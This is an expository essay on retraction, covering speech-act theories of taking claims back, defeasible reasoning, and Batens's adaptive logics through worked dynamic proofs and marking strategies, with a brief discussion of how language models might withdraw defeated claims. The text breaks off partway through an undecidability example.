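# Retraction in adaptive logics and in language models: can AI systems withdraw earlier claims when new evidence defeats them?

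## What does it mean to retract a claim?

To retract a claim is to take it back. Suppose Mara reads a notice by the library door and tells a friend that the library closes at eight. On the way home she realises that the notice gave the summer hours, and it is November. "Scratch that," she texts, "I was reading the summer hours." She has withdrawn her claim without saying that the library closes at some other time, since for all she knows it closes at eight in winter too.

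Ordinary formal logic has no counterpart to Mara's text message, because once a line of a proof follows from the premises, it stays. Diderik Batens, a Belgian logician at Ghent University, developed *adaptive logics*, a family of logics in which a later line of a proof can remove an earlier line's status as derived, and a still later line can restore it. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, also make claims. Can they withdraw a claim when new evidence defeats it? And can developers train that behaviour into a model, or do they have to build it into the model's reasoning procedure?

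Mara had options other than retracting. If she had looked up the winter hours, she might have texted "It doesn't close at eight", which is a *denial*, the assertion that a claim is false. "It closes at six, not eight" is a *correction*, which takes back the old claim and replaces it with a new one. She could also have kept quiet. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) describes a speaker, Shannon, who announces that Albert will arrive in fifteen minutes, then learns from a text that work has held him up. She mentions it only when someone asks an hour later. Shannon had stopped standing by her statement well before that, but nobody else could know, and she risks people no longer taking her word.

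A denial on its own can leave a mess. A speaker who asserts that it is raining and later asserts that it is not has made two incompatible assertions. If she first takes the earlier one back, she has contradicted nothing. (In practice most listeners will hear the retraction inside the denial, which is one reason the two are easy to confuse.)

Denying that you made a claim is different from retracting it. In 2014 the *Irish Times* quoted Donald Trump comparing Scottish wind farms to the Lockerbie bombing, and he tweeted that he had never said it. Caponetto argues in *Actually, Scratch That!* that this cannot count as a retraction, because people can only take back what they admit they said.

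### What a retraction undoes

Caponetto works in speech-act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what people do by speaking, such as promising, ordering, apologising and asserting. On her account, an assertion obliges the speaker to have reasons for the claim, and it entitles the listener to ask for those reasons and to repeat the claim on the speaker's authority. A retraction is a second act meant to end that obligation and those entitlements.

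Retracting a claim ends its normative effects, such as the speaker's commitment to it, only from that moment on. The speaker still made the claim, and those effects were real until the retraction. Retraction also doesn't undo the claim's causal effects. If the claim made a listener angry, the listener may well stay angry.

Two further points in Caponetto's account matter when the speaker is a machine. First, a speaker can retract a claim without having been at fault for making it. Suppose Tom promises to come to dinner, you tell the others he is coming, and then his car breaks down. You take your statement back, but you had good reason to make it. Second, the speaker's later conduct can make a retraction defective without undoing it, for example if they go on to presuppose the claim.

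Bussière-Caraes and colleagues treat a retraction as a proposal that the other people in the conversation can reject, rather than something a speaker can do alone. In one of their examples, Shannon bets Raymond sixpence that it will rain, and Raymond accepts. Shannon then looks at the forecast and tries to take the bet back, but Raymond tells her it is too late. This example is convincing, as are their similar ones about promises and resignations. It is less clear what it would mean to refuse someone's retraction of a plain statement of fact, since Raymond can insist that it will rain but can hardly make Shannon keep vouching for it.

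Their account of how a retraction affects the rest of the conversation is more useful here. Shannon says it is raining. Albert fetches an umbrella and remarks that it is blue. Shannon then looks out of the window and takes her claim back. What do they now agree on?

Bussière-Caraes and colleagues represent shared information as the set of possible situations that the speakers have not yet ruled out. Shannon's claim ruled out the dry ones, and Albert's remark ruled out those in which the umbrella was not blue. To retract Shannon's claim, the speakers go back to the moment before Shannon spoke, leave out the claim, and replay every later contribution that still makes sense without it. This keeps the information that the umbrella is blue, which nobody has questioned and which rewinding alone would discard.

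Retracting a claim can also remove conclusions that depended on it. Suppose one person asserts A, another adds that if A then B, and the first concludes "A, therefore B". If the first person then retracts A, replaying the conversation without that assertion keeps the conditional but loses B, because the last step took A for granted. The record that the first person once asserted A remains. This procedure is laborious, since someone has to keep track of what depended on what. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues accept this because, in their view, retractions really are hard work.

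### Why allow it at all?

In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, Krabbe (1999) considers whether the disruption caused by retraction is reason to forbid it in discussions where each side seriously tries to convince the other. If people could retract at will, nobody could build a case. For example, one party might admit that a witness is trustworthy, and the other might build an argument on that admission, only for the first to decide that the witness is perhaps not so trustworthy.

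Krabbe gives four reasons for allowing retraction. First, a discussion that starts from a dispute can only succeed if one side gives up the thesis or the other gives up its doubt. Second, people change their minds when they argue, so a model without retraction would fit practice badly. Third, a person who never withdraws a claim, even against cogent arguments, is hardly reasonable. Fourth, people contradict themselves. Someone who answers a question by saying that she never answers questions, for example, has to drop one of her commitments once the contradiction is noticed.

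Krabbe's solution is to permit retractions but attach consequences to them. Suppose Peter claims that the fine skating weather will hold, because John says the almanac forecasts it. Olga asks whether the almanac is reliable. Peter concedes that it may not be and cites the weather reports instead. Under Krabbe's rule, Peter gives up the premise that the almanac is reliable and the premises he combined with it, including the one about John, so Olga gains nothing by asking whether John is trustworthy. Peter keeps his thesis about the weather, which the reports now support.

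Peter's thesis stands, whereas B fell along with A in the earlier case, because the two claims entered the conversation differently. Peter had asserted his thesis before he offered any argument for it, while B was there only as a consequence of A. Which other claims a retraction removes therefore depends on where those claims came from.

### A second "quality" of judgement

Traditional logic sorted judgements by their *quality*. Aristotle recognised two qualities, affirming something of a subject ("Socrates is ill") and denying it ("Socrates is not ill"). Since Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, most logicians have recognised only one act, assertion, and have treated denying that Socrates is ill as asserting "Socrates is not ill".

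*Adaptive Logics as a Necessary Tool for Relative Rationality* (Batens, 2014) calls some lines of a proof IN and others OUT. A formula on an OUT line does not count as derived at that stage. Batens's logics can be read as bringing back a second quality, with retraction in the place that denial used to hold, though this is a reader's interpretation and not his own wording.

The gloss has some merit. Frege treated denial as the assertion of a negation, but this approach does not work for retraction. Mara's message does not amount to "the library does not close at eight", which claims more than she knows. Nor does it amount to "I don't know when the library closes", since someone who had never said anything about the library could say that.

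The analogy is limited because a retraction requires an earlier assertion, whereas people can affirm or deny something nobody has mentioned before. Retraction is therefore more a second kind of *move* than a second quality in Aristotle's sense, and some would add that such moves belong to the reasoner and not to logic.

### Conclusions that do not survive

Γ ⊢ A means that A follows from the premises Γ. A consequence relation is *monotonic* if adding premises never removes a conclusion, so whenever Γ ⊢ A, Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ A for any premises Δ. Classical logic is monotonic. For example, "every branch library closes at eight" and "Mill Road is a branch library" imply that Mill Road closes at eight, and this conclusion still follows whatever premises are added.

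A relation is *non-monotonic* if, for some premises, Γ ⊢ A holds but Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ A does not. For example, one may conclude from wet grass that it has rained, but this conclusion no longer follows if one adds the premise that the sprinkler was on all night.

A non-monotonic relation pairs one set of premises with some conclusions and a larger set with others, but it does not withdraw anything itself. Retraction requires a reasoner who has already drawn a conclusion. For example, someone who sees wet grass and concludes that it rained may withdraw that claim after learning that the sprinkler was on.

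Information that removes the support for a conclusion is a *defeater*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes two kinds, which the philosopher John Pollock distinguished. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. For example, a wall looks red to you, but the person who painted it tells you it is white. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the link between the reason and the conclusion. For example, the wall looks red, but you learn that red lamps are shining on it. A red wall would also look red under those lamps, so you have no reason to think the wall isn't red, but its looking red is no longer much evidence that it is.

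An undercutting defeater calls only for retraction. Mara's discovery about the summer hours was an undercutting defeater, so it did not justify denying her claim. Defeaters can also be defeated. If you then find out that the red lamps were off when you looked, the wall's appearance is evidence again and you may restore your original claim. This is called *reinstatement*.

All these examples involve new information. Batens (2001), in *A General Characterization of Adaptive Logics*, calls this the *external dynamics* of reasoning, in which new premises lead the reasoner to withdraw earlier conclusions. He also describes an *internal dynamics*, in which the premises stay the same and the reasoner withdraws a conclusion because further reasoning has revealed more about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, Pollock called the external kind synchronic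 and the internal kind diachronic.

The internal kind is less familiar, so here is a small case. A file contains four statements:

- Ann spent all of Monday in Ghent.
- Either Ann did not spend all of Monday in Ghent, or she met Bram.
- Ann signed the lease in person.
- Everyone who signed the lease in person did so in Paris on Monday.

A reader who has all four statements combines the first two and concludes that Ann met Bram. Then she combines the last two and sees that Ann was in Paris on Monday, so the file contradicts itself about Ghent. Her conclusion about Bram relied on the file being consistent on that point, so she withdraws it, even though no new statement has come in. But she has no grounds to say that Ann did *not* meet Bram.

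Batens (2002), in *On a Partial Decision Method for Dynamic Proofs*, gives a simpler example with five premises: p, "not-p or r", q, "not-q or s", and not-p. Someone who presumes that contradictions are false can derive r from the first two premises and s from the next two. But the premises include both p and not-p, so r must be retracted. Nothing in the premises contradicts q, so s stands. The retraction is local, whereas in classical logic every sentence would follow from the contradiction.

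Adaptive logics handle both dynamics within a proof, using a rule that marks lines as out. On this view, an ordinary proof is a limiting case, which Batens (2022) describes in *The dynamic proofs of defeasible logics* as a dynamic proof in which new lines have no effect on earlier ones.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text, the *context*, and outputs a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Given "The library closes at", it might assign a high probability to "eight", a lower one to "six" and almost none to "purple". A program picks one token, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the function again on the longer text. An answer of several paragraphs takes many hundreds of these steps.

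When a user replies with new evidence, the reply is also added to the context, so the model's next answer can depend on both its earlier claim and the evidence against it. In this basic loop, text is added but never removed, so the earlier claim stays in the context and the model can retract it only in later text. Mara was in much the same position with her friend.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes* (Yang and Jia, 2025) uses "retraction" for a model's acknowledgment of errors in its earlier answers. That is narrower than Caponetto's sense, in which a speaker can retract a claim without admitting fault.

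The numbers inside the function are its *weights*. A large model has many billions of them, and *training* sets their values. In the first and longest phase, a training program runs the model on existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Developers then usually *fine-tune* the model by training it further on chosen examples or on rewards for good answers. Once people are using the model, its weights normally stay fixed, so if it appears to learn something during a conversation, that is because the context has changed.

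Engineers call running a trained model "inference", whether or not it involves logical inference. The *inference procedure* is everything that happens between the model receiving its input and the user getting an answer. It includes the loop that generates tokens one at a time, the rule for picking each token, any working notes the model writes before its final answer, and any other program that searches for information or checks the output.

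A developer who wants a model to withdraw defeated claims can change its weights, for instance by fine-tuning on conversations in which a speaker takes back a claim at the right moment. Or she can keep the weights and change the procedure, such as by adding a step that lists the model's earlier claims whenever new evidence comes in and checks each claim against that evidence.

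## How does an adaptive logic take back a line of a proof?

Adaptive logics began with the practical problem of reasoning from a theory that was meant to be consistent but turned out to contradict itself. Batens points out that people who want a consistent replacement usually keep reasoning from the old theory, rather than starting from scratch, to find out where the contradictions are and what requirements any replacement must meet.

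Physics has had such episodes. *Inconsistencies and the Dynamics of Science* describes two accounts of the heat engine that clash when combined. In one, the engine merely transfers heat from a hot reservoir to a cold one, while in the other it converts heat into work. Another case is Max Planck's work on black-body radiation, which used classical and quantum hypotheses that contradict each other. According to the same paper, Batens designed the first adaptive logic around 1980.

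### Too many conclusions, or too few

In this section, ¬p means "not p", p∧q means "p and q", p∨q means "p or q", and p⊃q means "if p then q". If a theory yields both p and ¬p, classical logic lets us derive any sentence r from it. First, p gives p∨r, because an "or" statement is true when at least one side is true. Then ¬p rules out p, which leaves r by *disjunctive syllogism*, the step from A∨B and ¬A to B. The theory therefore proves everything, so nobody can use it to find out what is worth keeping.

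A *paraconsistent* logic is one in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. Batens starts from a paraconsistent logic called CLuN, which keeps all the classical rules for "and", "or" and "if". It also requires at least one of A and ¬A to be true, but allows both to be. Disjunctive syllogism, the inference from p and ¬p∨r to r, then fails, because if p and ¬p are both true, ¬p∨r is true whether or not r is. The same rule would also let us infer ¬r, since ¬p implies ¬p∨¬r.

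CLuN drops the rule everywhere, even in parts of the theory that the contradiction does not affect. It does not yield s from q and ¬q∨s, even if q has nothing to do with the contradiction about p. A physicist who reasoned this way would lose many sound conclusions.

Batens wanted a logic that blocks some *applications* of a classical rule and keeps the rule itself. Disjunctive syllogism should work on q and fail on p. But the reasoner may not know at the start which statements the theory contradicts, because contradictions can surface late.

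From q and ¬q∨s, CLuN proves s∨(q∧¬q), which is weaker than s alone. It means that either s is true or the theory contradicts itself about q. If we presume that q∧¬q is false, we get s. If we also record this presumption, we will know what to take back if it fails.

### Three parts

Batens defines an adaptive logic by three components, in what he calls the standard format.

- The *lower limit logic* is a monotonic logic whose rules hold without exception. Here it is CLuN.
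- The *set of abnormalities*, written Ω, contains the formulas that the logic presumes false until the premises require otherwise. They all share a logical form, in this case A∧¬A.
- The *strategy* settles what to do when the premises require at least one of several abnormalities to be true without settling which.

The *upper limit logic* is the lower limit logic plus the requirement that no abnormality can be true. If you start from CLuN and forbid contradictions, you get classical logic. The adaptive logic then has the same consequences as classical logic whenever the premises are consistent.

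None of this depends on CLuN. Batens says that its use in the first papers was "largely accidental" and came from his earlier work, where it had turned out to be the basic system of a very large family of paraconsistent logics.

### The rules for writing and marking lines

A line in an adaptive proof has a number, a formula, a justification (the earlier lines and the rule used to derive the formula) and a *condition*, which is the set of abnormalities that the reasoner assumes are false in deriving it. The reasoner can add lines using three rules. Below, Γ is the set of premises, ∅ is the empty set, and Dab(Θ) is the disjunction ("or" statement) of the abnormalities in a finite set Θ.

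- **PREM** (premise): any member of Γ may go on a new line, with condition ∅.
- **RU** (unconditional rule): if B follows from A₁, …, Aₙ in the lower limit logic, and the proof has those formulas on lines with conditions Δ₁, …, Δₙ, then B may go on a new line with condition Δ₁∪…∪Δₙ.
- **RC** (conditional rule): if only B∨Dab(Θ) follows from A₁, …, Aₙ in the lower limit logic, then B may still go on a new line, with condition Δ₁∪…∪Δₙ∪Θ.

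RC is the only rule that introduces a presumption. RU passes existing presumptions along.

These rules only add lines. Retraction comes from the *marking definition*, which the reasoner reapplies each time the proof gets longer. A marked line is OUT and an unmarked line is IN. The definition depends on the strategy, and the oldest and simplest strategy is *Reliability*.

Say that the proof has reached stage s when it has s lines. Look for disjunctions of abnormalities that stand on a line with condition ∅, so that they follow from the premises without any presumption. Discard any such disjunction if the proof also contains, with condition ∅, a shorter one made from some of the same abnormalities. Those that remain are the minimal ones. The set Uₛ(Γ) of formulas that are *unreliable* at stage s contains every abnormality that appears in any of them. Then:

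> Line i, with condition Δ, is marked at stage s if and only if Δ ∩ Uₛ(Γ) ≠ ∅.

A line goes OUT when it assumes that something now under suspicion is false. The definition depends only on the current stage, not on the line's earlier marks. So if an abnormality leaves the unreliable set, the lines that it alone had kept OUT come back IN without a separate rule of reinstatement. Batens (2020) notes in *Devising the Set of Abnormalities for a Given Defeasible Rule* that which lines are IN or OUT at a given stage is decidable, meaning that a fixed procedure always settles it in finitely many steps.

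### Nine lines

Batens illustrates the rules with a nine-line proof. His letters have no particular meaning, but the proof is easier to follow with a story attached. An auditor is going through a file about an office on a certain Monday. The file says:

1. The clerk was in (p), the safe was locked (q), and it was a public holiday (t).
2. Either the clerk was not in, or she signed for a parcel (r).
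3. Either the safe was not locked, or the cash is untouched (s).
4. Either the clerk was not in, or the safe was not locked.
5. If it was a public holiday, the clerk was not in.

Here is the proof, with the status of each line after the last two steps.

| Line | Formula | From | Condition | Stage 8 | Stage 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (p∧q)∧t | PREM | ∅ | IN | IN |
| 2 | ¬p∨r | PREM | ∅ | IN | IN |
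| 3 | ¬q∨s | PREM | ∅ | IN | IN |
| 4 | ¬p∨¬q | PREM | ∅ | IN | IN |
| 5 | t⊃¬p | PREM | ∅ | IN | IN |
| 6 | r | 1, 2, RC | {p∧¬p} | **OUT** | **OUT** |
| 7 | s | 1, 3, RC | {q∧¬q} | **OUT** | IN |
| 8 | (p∧¬p)∨(q∧¬q) | 1, 4, RU | ∅ | IN | IN |
| 9 | p∧¬p | 1, 5, RU | ∅ | – | IN |

At line 6 the auditor concludes that the clerk signed for the parcel, assuming the file is consistent about whether the clerk was in. At line 7 she concludes that the cash is untouched, assuming the file is consistent about the safe. After seven lines the proof contains no disjunction of abnormalities, so U₇(Γ) is empty and every line is IN.

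She then compares lines 1 and 4. According to the file, the clerk was in and the safe was locked, but one of these was not so. The file is therefore contradictory about the clerk if ¬p is the true half of line 4, and about the safe if ¬q is. Line 8 records this, and its condition is ∅ because it follows in CLuN without any presumption. Now U₈(Γ) = {p∧¬p, q∧¬q}. The auditor knows that at least one of her two presumptions has failed but cannot tell which, so under Reliability she takes back both conclusions.

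Line 9 uses the public holiday. From t and t⊃¬p she gets ¬p, which contradicts the p in line 1. This step needs no presumption, unlike those at lines 6 and 7, because "if" keeps its classical rules in CLuN. (Unlike classical logic, CLuN treats t⊃¬p and ¬t∨¬p differently.) Now p∧¬p is derived by itself on the empty condition, so the longer disjunction on line 8 is no longer minimal. U₉(Γ) shrinks to {p∧¬p}, and line 7 is IN again.

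Line 8 never goes OUT. It is as true at stage 9 as at stage 8, but it is no longer a reason to doubt that the file is consistent about the safe, because the contradiction about the clerk is enough to account for it. The conclusion about the cash returned because the auditor learned more about what had gone wrong. She learned this from premises she already had, so its return is an example of internal dynamics.

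If lines 1 to 5 are the only premises, no further step changes these marks, so s is *finally derivable* in Batens's terminology and r is not.

### When new evidence comes in

Now suppose that a caretaker tells the auditor that the safe was not locked on Monday. This adds the premise ¬q.

| Line | Formula | From | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ¬q | PREM | ∅ |
| 11 | q∧¬q | 1, 10, RU | ∅ |

The first nine lines remain correct applications of the rules, since a larger set of premises permits everything that the smaller one did. But after line 11 the unreliable set is {p∧¬p, q∧¬q} again, so the new evidence defeats line 7, which had survived an earlier challenge. Line 7 goes OUT and stays OUT, since no later step can remove q∧¬q from the unreliable set when the premises prove it outright.

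The mark appears only at line 11, though. At stage 10, the proof contains both the caretaker's statement and the old conclusion that the cash is untouched, and both are IN. The auditor already has evidence against her presumption, but the marking definition uses only abnormalities that have been derived, and she derives this one only when she combines the caretaker's statement with line 1. So even the external dynamics depends on a step of reasoning, and a reasoner who took in new evidence without drawing this consequence would go on asserting s.

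### What a mark leaves in place

A retracted line stays in the proof with its number, formula, justification and condition unchanged, so the logic can restore it without a new derivation.

Marking a line also does not add its negation to the proof. Here ¬s is not a line of the proof and does not follow from the eleven lines, so the auditor, like Mara, has withdrawn a claim without denying it. She has no grounds for saying that somebody took the cash.

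Batens describes a translation that shows what she still has. It replaces each line "A, on condition Δ" with the formula A∨Dab(Δ), and the result is an ordinary proof in the lower limit logic that uses only PREM and RU. Line 7 becomes s∨(q∧¬q), which means that either the cash is untouched or the file is inconsistent about the safe. This weaker claim follows from the premises at every stage, whether line 7 is IN or OUT. Marking line 7 retracts only the step from this claim to s.

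When a line is retracted, any conclusions that rest on it are retracted too, because a line derived by RU inherits the conditions of the lines it was derived from. Suppose the auditor had combined lines 6 and 7 into r∧s, "the clerk signed for the parcel and the cash is untouched". The new line would have the condition {p∧¬p, q∧¬q} and would go OUT at stage 8 along with lines 6 and 7. It would stay OUT at stage 9, even though s is restored, because its condition still requires the file to be consistent about the clerk.

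The marking definition does not trace r∧s back through the steps that led to it. Each line carries its own complete list of presumptions, so checking it takes one comparison with the unreliable set. In the conversations in the previous section, the speakers had to rewind and replay to find out what depended on a withdrawn claim. Here the proof does that bookkeeping as it goes along. (Truth maintenance systems, earlier computer programs for withdrawing conclusions, also keep records of dependence.)

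A condition can list more than the conclusion needs. RU lets the auditor derive s∨¬s from s, and the new line inherits the condition {q∧¬q}. When s goes OUT, so does this line, although s∨¬s is a law of CLuN and needs no support from the file. But the auditor can derive it again with condition ∅, and a formula counts as derived if at least one of its lines is IN.

### A less cautious strategy

Reliability took back both r and s at stage 8, when the auditor knew only that at least one presumption had failed. Sometimes this seems too strict. Consider a second file, in which u means that the cash was safe:

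- The clerk was in and the safe was locked: p∧q.
- Either the clerk was not in or the safe was not locked: ¬p∨¬q.
- Either the clerk was not in or the cash was safe: ¬p∨u.
- Either the safe was not locked or the cash was safe: ¬q∨u.

The file is contradictory about the clerk or about the safe. If it is contradictory only about the clerk, the statement that the safe was locked is reliable, and u (the cash was safe) follows from it. If it is contradictory only about the safe, u follows from the clerk's presence. But Reliability treats both statements as unreliable, so u cannot be derived.

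The *Minimal Abnormality* strategy accepts u. At any stage, consider the ways to pick one abnormality from each minimal disjunction in the proof. Each collection of picks is a possible diagnosis of what is wrong. Discard a collection if another one is a proper part of it, and call the set of those that remain Φₛ(Γ). A line with formula A and condition Δ is IN at stage s if and only if:

1. some collection in Φₛ(Γ) has no member in common with Δ, and
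2. for every collection φ in Φₛ(Γ), the proof contains a line with formula A whose condition has no member in common with φ.

Informally, the line's own presumptions have to hold on at least one diagnosis, and for every diagnosis the proof has to contain an argument for A that works on it. The argument can differ from one diagnosis to another.

| Line | Formula | From | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
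| 1 | p∧q | PREM | ∅ |
| 2 | ¬p∨¬q | PREM | ∅ |
| 3 | ¬p∨u | PREM | ∅ |
| 4 | ¬q∨u | PREM | ∅ |
| 5 | u | 1, 3, RC | {p∧¬p} |
| 6 | (p∧¬p)∨(q∧¬q) | 1, 2, RU | ∅ |
| 7 | u | 1, 4, RC | {q∧¬q} |

Stage 6 has two diagnoses, {p∧¬p} and {q∧¬q}. The argument on line 5 holds under the second but not the first, and the proof has no other argument for u, so line 5 goes OUT. Line 7 supplies an argument that holds under the first, and both lines are then IN. Under Reliability, both lines are OUT at stage 7 and stay OUT. The auditor got u back here by finding a second argument for it, without learning more about which statement was at fault.

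Heyninck and Straßer (2016), in *Relations between assumption-based approaches in nonmonotonic logic and formal argumentation*, call the strategies "retraction mechanisms". They describe a third, *normal selections*, under which a line goes OUT only once the proof establishes, with condition ∅, the disjunction of that line's condition. The three strategies give different results at stage 8 of the nine-line proof if the auditor has also derived r∧s from lines 6 and 7 together, and r∨s twice, once from each of them.

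| Strategy | r | s | r∨s | r∧s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | OUT | OUT | OUT | OUT |
| Minimal Abnormality | OUT | OUT | IN | OUT |
| Normal selections | IN | IN | IN | OUT |

The normal selections strategy is the most permissive of the three. Under it, the auditor can still assert r and can still assert s, but she cannot assert their conjunction, which is an odd position to defend to a client.

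The choice between Reliability and Minimal Abnormality is harder. Under Minimal Abnormality, we set aside the possibility that the second file is contradictory about both the clerk and the safe, because the premises don't force both contradictions. That is sensible if mistakes in such files are rare and unconnected. But if one careless person wrote the whole file, two mistakes are hardly less likely than one, and Reliability seems better. Batens treats the choice as dependent on the context of application. He also notes that proofs are simple under Reliability and rather complicated under Minimal Abnormality.

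Batens presented the Minimal Abnormality strategy in a 1986 article. The Reliability strategy is older but was published later. It comes from the oldest paper on adaptive logics, which appeared in a book that took ten years to come out, as Batens explains in a footnote.

### The same logic without the proofs

Batens says that reflection on dynamic proofs led to the discovery of adaptive logics. But one can also define the consequences of these logics without proofs, by selecting *models*. A model specifies, for every formula, whether it is true. In a CLuN model, a formula and its negation may both be true, but at least one of them always is.

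For a model M, let Ab(M) be the set of abnormalities that are true in it. Among the models that make all the premises true, each strategy keeps some and ignores the rest:

- Under Reliability, M is selected if Ab(M) ⊆ U(Γ), where U(Γ) is the set of abnormalities that are unreliable given everything the premises imply in the lower limit logic.
- Under Minimal Abnormality, M is selected if no other model M′ of the premises has Ab(M′) ⊂ Ab(M), that is, if no model of the premises has only some of M's abnormalities and no others.

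A formula is a consequence of the premises if it is true in every selected model.

The second file has three kinds of model, ignoring those with needless extra contradictions. In the first kind, only p is contradictory, so ¬q is false and the premise ¬q∨u makes u true. In the second, only q is contradictory, so ¬p is false and ¬p∨u makes u true. In the third, both are contradictory, so ¬p and ¬q make these two premises true even if u is false. Minimal Abnormality excludes the third kind because the first two have fewer abnormalities. Reliability keeps the third kind, so u does not follow under Reliability.

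In terms of models, an additional premise can remove a conclusion because it can change which models are selected. In classical logic a new premise only eliminates models, so whatever was true in all of them is true in all that remain. The same holds for the full set of CLuN models, but not for the selected ones. In the selected models of the nine-line file, p is contradictory, q is not, and s is true. The caretaker's ¬q eliminates all of these models. The logic then selects from models that were previously too abnormal, and s is false in some of those it selects, so s no longer follows.

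Batens states that the two definitions agree for both strategies, meaning that a formula is true in all selected models exactly when it is finally derivable. For any premises, Reliability gives at least the consequences of the lower limit logic, Minimal Abnormality gives at least those of Reliability, and the upper limit logic gives at least those of Minimal Abnormality. The models leave out the order of events. They determine that s follows from the first file, but not that a careful reader of that file will assert s, withdraw it and assert it again.

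### Abnormalities need choosing with care

Batens shows that not every seemingly reasonable list of contradictions can serve as Ω. With some lower limit logics, a list that includes too many contradictions produces what he calls a *flip-flop* logic, which behaves classically while the premises are consistent but falls back to the lower limit logic as soon as they contain a single contradiction.

His five-premise example from the previous section shows how this happens. The premises are p, ¬p∨r, q, ¬q∨s and ¬p, and s ought to remain a consequence. Suppose the lower limit logic is richer than CLuN and, like classical logic, allows the step from ¬p to ¬(p∧s). Suppose also that Ω contains every contradiction, however complex.

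The premises about q give s∨(q∧¬q), which together with p gives (p∧s)∨(q∧¬q). But ¬p gives ¬(p∧s), so it follows without any presumption that either p∧s or q is contradictory. Neither half of this disjunction follows on its own, so the disjunction is minimal. The contradiction about p therefore makes q∧¬q unreliable, even though it had no connection with q, and s goes OUT.

The solution is to count as abnormalities only contradictions in the simplest formulas, those without logical symbols such as "and". The contradiction in p∧s is then no longer an abnormality, and s is IN. CLuN itself doesn't need this restriction because it doesn't allow the step from ¬p to ¬(p∧s). Whether a retraction stays local therefore depends on both the marking definition and the presumptions the logic allows.

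Batens writes that adaptive logics have come to seem less general over the years than they did at first, when they appeared fit for nearly all circumstances. Corrective adaptive logics, which deal with faulty premises, turned out to depend heavily on context, and sometimes one has to tailor the logic to its application. Choosing the three parts of the logic requires judgement, after which the marks follow automatically.

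### Generalising from examples

Contradictions are only one kind of abnormality. Batens and Haesaert (2001), in *On Classical Adaptive Logics of Induction*, use the same format for inductive generalisation, the step from observed cases to a claim about all cases. Here the lower limit logic is classical logic. An abnormality is a formula of the form ∃A∧∃¬A, where A contains no names of individuals. It means that some things fit a certain pattern and others do not, as in "some swans are white and some swans are not". In the upper limit logic, whatever is true of one thing is true of everything. This logic is, Batens and Haesaert write, "no good for being applied to the real world", but uniformity is very useful as a presumption to hold until the data refute it.

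Here is their main example, with mushrooms in place of their letters. A collector has noted that:

- mushroom *a* grows on wood, has no ring and is not bitter;
- mushroom *b* does not grow on wood, has a ring and is bitter;
- mushroom *c* grows on wood and is bitter;
- mushroom *d* has a ring;
- mushroom *e* does not grow on wood.

RC allows her to infer from *b* that all ringed mushrooms are bitter, on the condition that mushrooms are uniform in this respect. She can then use RU to predict that *d* is bitter. Nothing in the notes counts against this, so both lines stay IN. She may also infer from *a* that no mushroom on wood is bitter, but *c* directly refutes that, so the line goes OUT.

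Two of the collector's generalisations are each compatible with her notes but conflict over *c*. From *a* she infers that mushrooms on wood have no ring, so *c* has none. From *b* she infers that bitter mushrooms have a ring, so *c* has one. At least one generalisation is false and the notes do not show which, so both go OUT along with their predictions. This has the same structure as stage 8 of the auditor's proof. If the collector then goes back to *c* and finds a ring, the first generalisation is refuted and the second comes back IN.

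Prior knowledge can also break the tie. Batens and Haesaert describe an earlier inductive logic in which a generalisation from past inquiry takes priority over a new one. If the collector adds to her notes the established view that mushrooms on wood have no ring, that generalisation and its prediction about *c* return, and its rival stays OUT.

The same mechanism stops her from generalising about properties she never checked. Since *e* does not grow on wood, it trivially fits the claim that every mushroom on wood is poisonous, so RC lets her write that down. But *e* also trivially fits the claim that no mushroom on wood is poisonous. The two claims can't both be true, because *a* does grow on wood, so the logic withdraws both.

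None of this required changing the marking definition. A logic that repairs faulty premises and one that goes beyond sound premises differ only in their assumptions. Batens lists further applications, including the search for explanations, conflicts between norms, and ambiguous language.

The inductive logics are crude in other ways. One positive case is enough for a generalisation, and one counterexample is enough to remove it. Batens says the earlier logic excludes statistical generalisations and quantities such as length or weight, and takes no account of degrees of confirmation or the number of cases for or against a claim. A collector who had found nine hundred bitter ringed mushrooms and one mild one would have to give up "ringed mushrooms are bitter", and she could not use the logic to say "nearly all of them are" instead.

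## Could a reasoner avoid retraction by waiting until it is certain?

While reading one short file, the auditor asserted that the cash was untouched, retracted the claim and then asserted it again. She could have avoided the retraction by waiting until she was sure. That policy works only if some conclusions can't be overturned by further reasoning and she can tell which ones.

### Conclusions that can always come back

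Batens captures the idea of a safe conclusion with *final derivability*. A formula A is finally derivable from the premises Γ if and only if some proof from Γ has a line i with formula A such that:

1. line i is IN at the current stage, and
2. every extension of the proof in which line i is OUT has a further extension in which line i is IN again.

We can picture this as a game in which a challenger adds correct lines to the proof to put line i OUT, and a defender then adds further correct lines to bring it back. A is finally derivable if the defender can answer every challenge.

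After seven lines of the auditor's proof, the claims about the parcel and the cash were both IN. But the claim about the cash was already safe, because the defender could answer every challenge to it. The claim about the parcel was bound to fail, because at least one challenge to it had no answer.

### Why finding a proof is not enough

A *positive test* for a logic is a systematic procedure that answers "yes" after finitely many steps whenever A follows from Γ. If A does not follow, the procedure may run forever. Classical logic has a positive test, even for sentences with "all" and "some", where no procedure settles every case. The test generates all the proofs from Γ in a fixed order and stops when one ends in A.

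This doesn't work for adaptive logics in general, because a proof in which A is IN may have an extension that puts A OUT for good. A theorem that Batens states for the Reliability strategy shows where the difficulty lies. A is finally derivable from Γ if and only if there is a finite set Δ of abnormalities such that:

- A∨Dab(Δ) follows from Γ in the lower limit logic, and
- Δ ∩ U(Γ) = ∅, meaning that none of the abnormalities in Δ is unreliable given everything that Γ implies.

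A search through proofs can confirm that A∨Dab(Δ) follows. But confirming that an abnormality is reliable requires knowing that certain disjunctions do *not* follow, and a search that has found no proof so far may still find one later. As Batens puts it, one needs to reason about the possible extensions of the proof, of which there are uncountably many.

Horsten and Welch (2007), in *The Undecidability of Propositional Adaptive Logic*, give an example in which the doubts never stop. Here it is with the auditor's letters, where q means that the safe was locked and s that the cash is untouched. The file has infinitely many pages, one for each clerk i, and rᵢ is some statement about that clerk. The premises are:

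- q
- ¬q∨s
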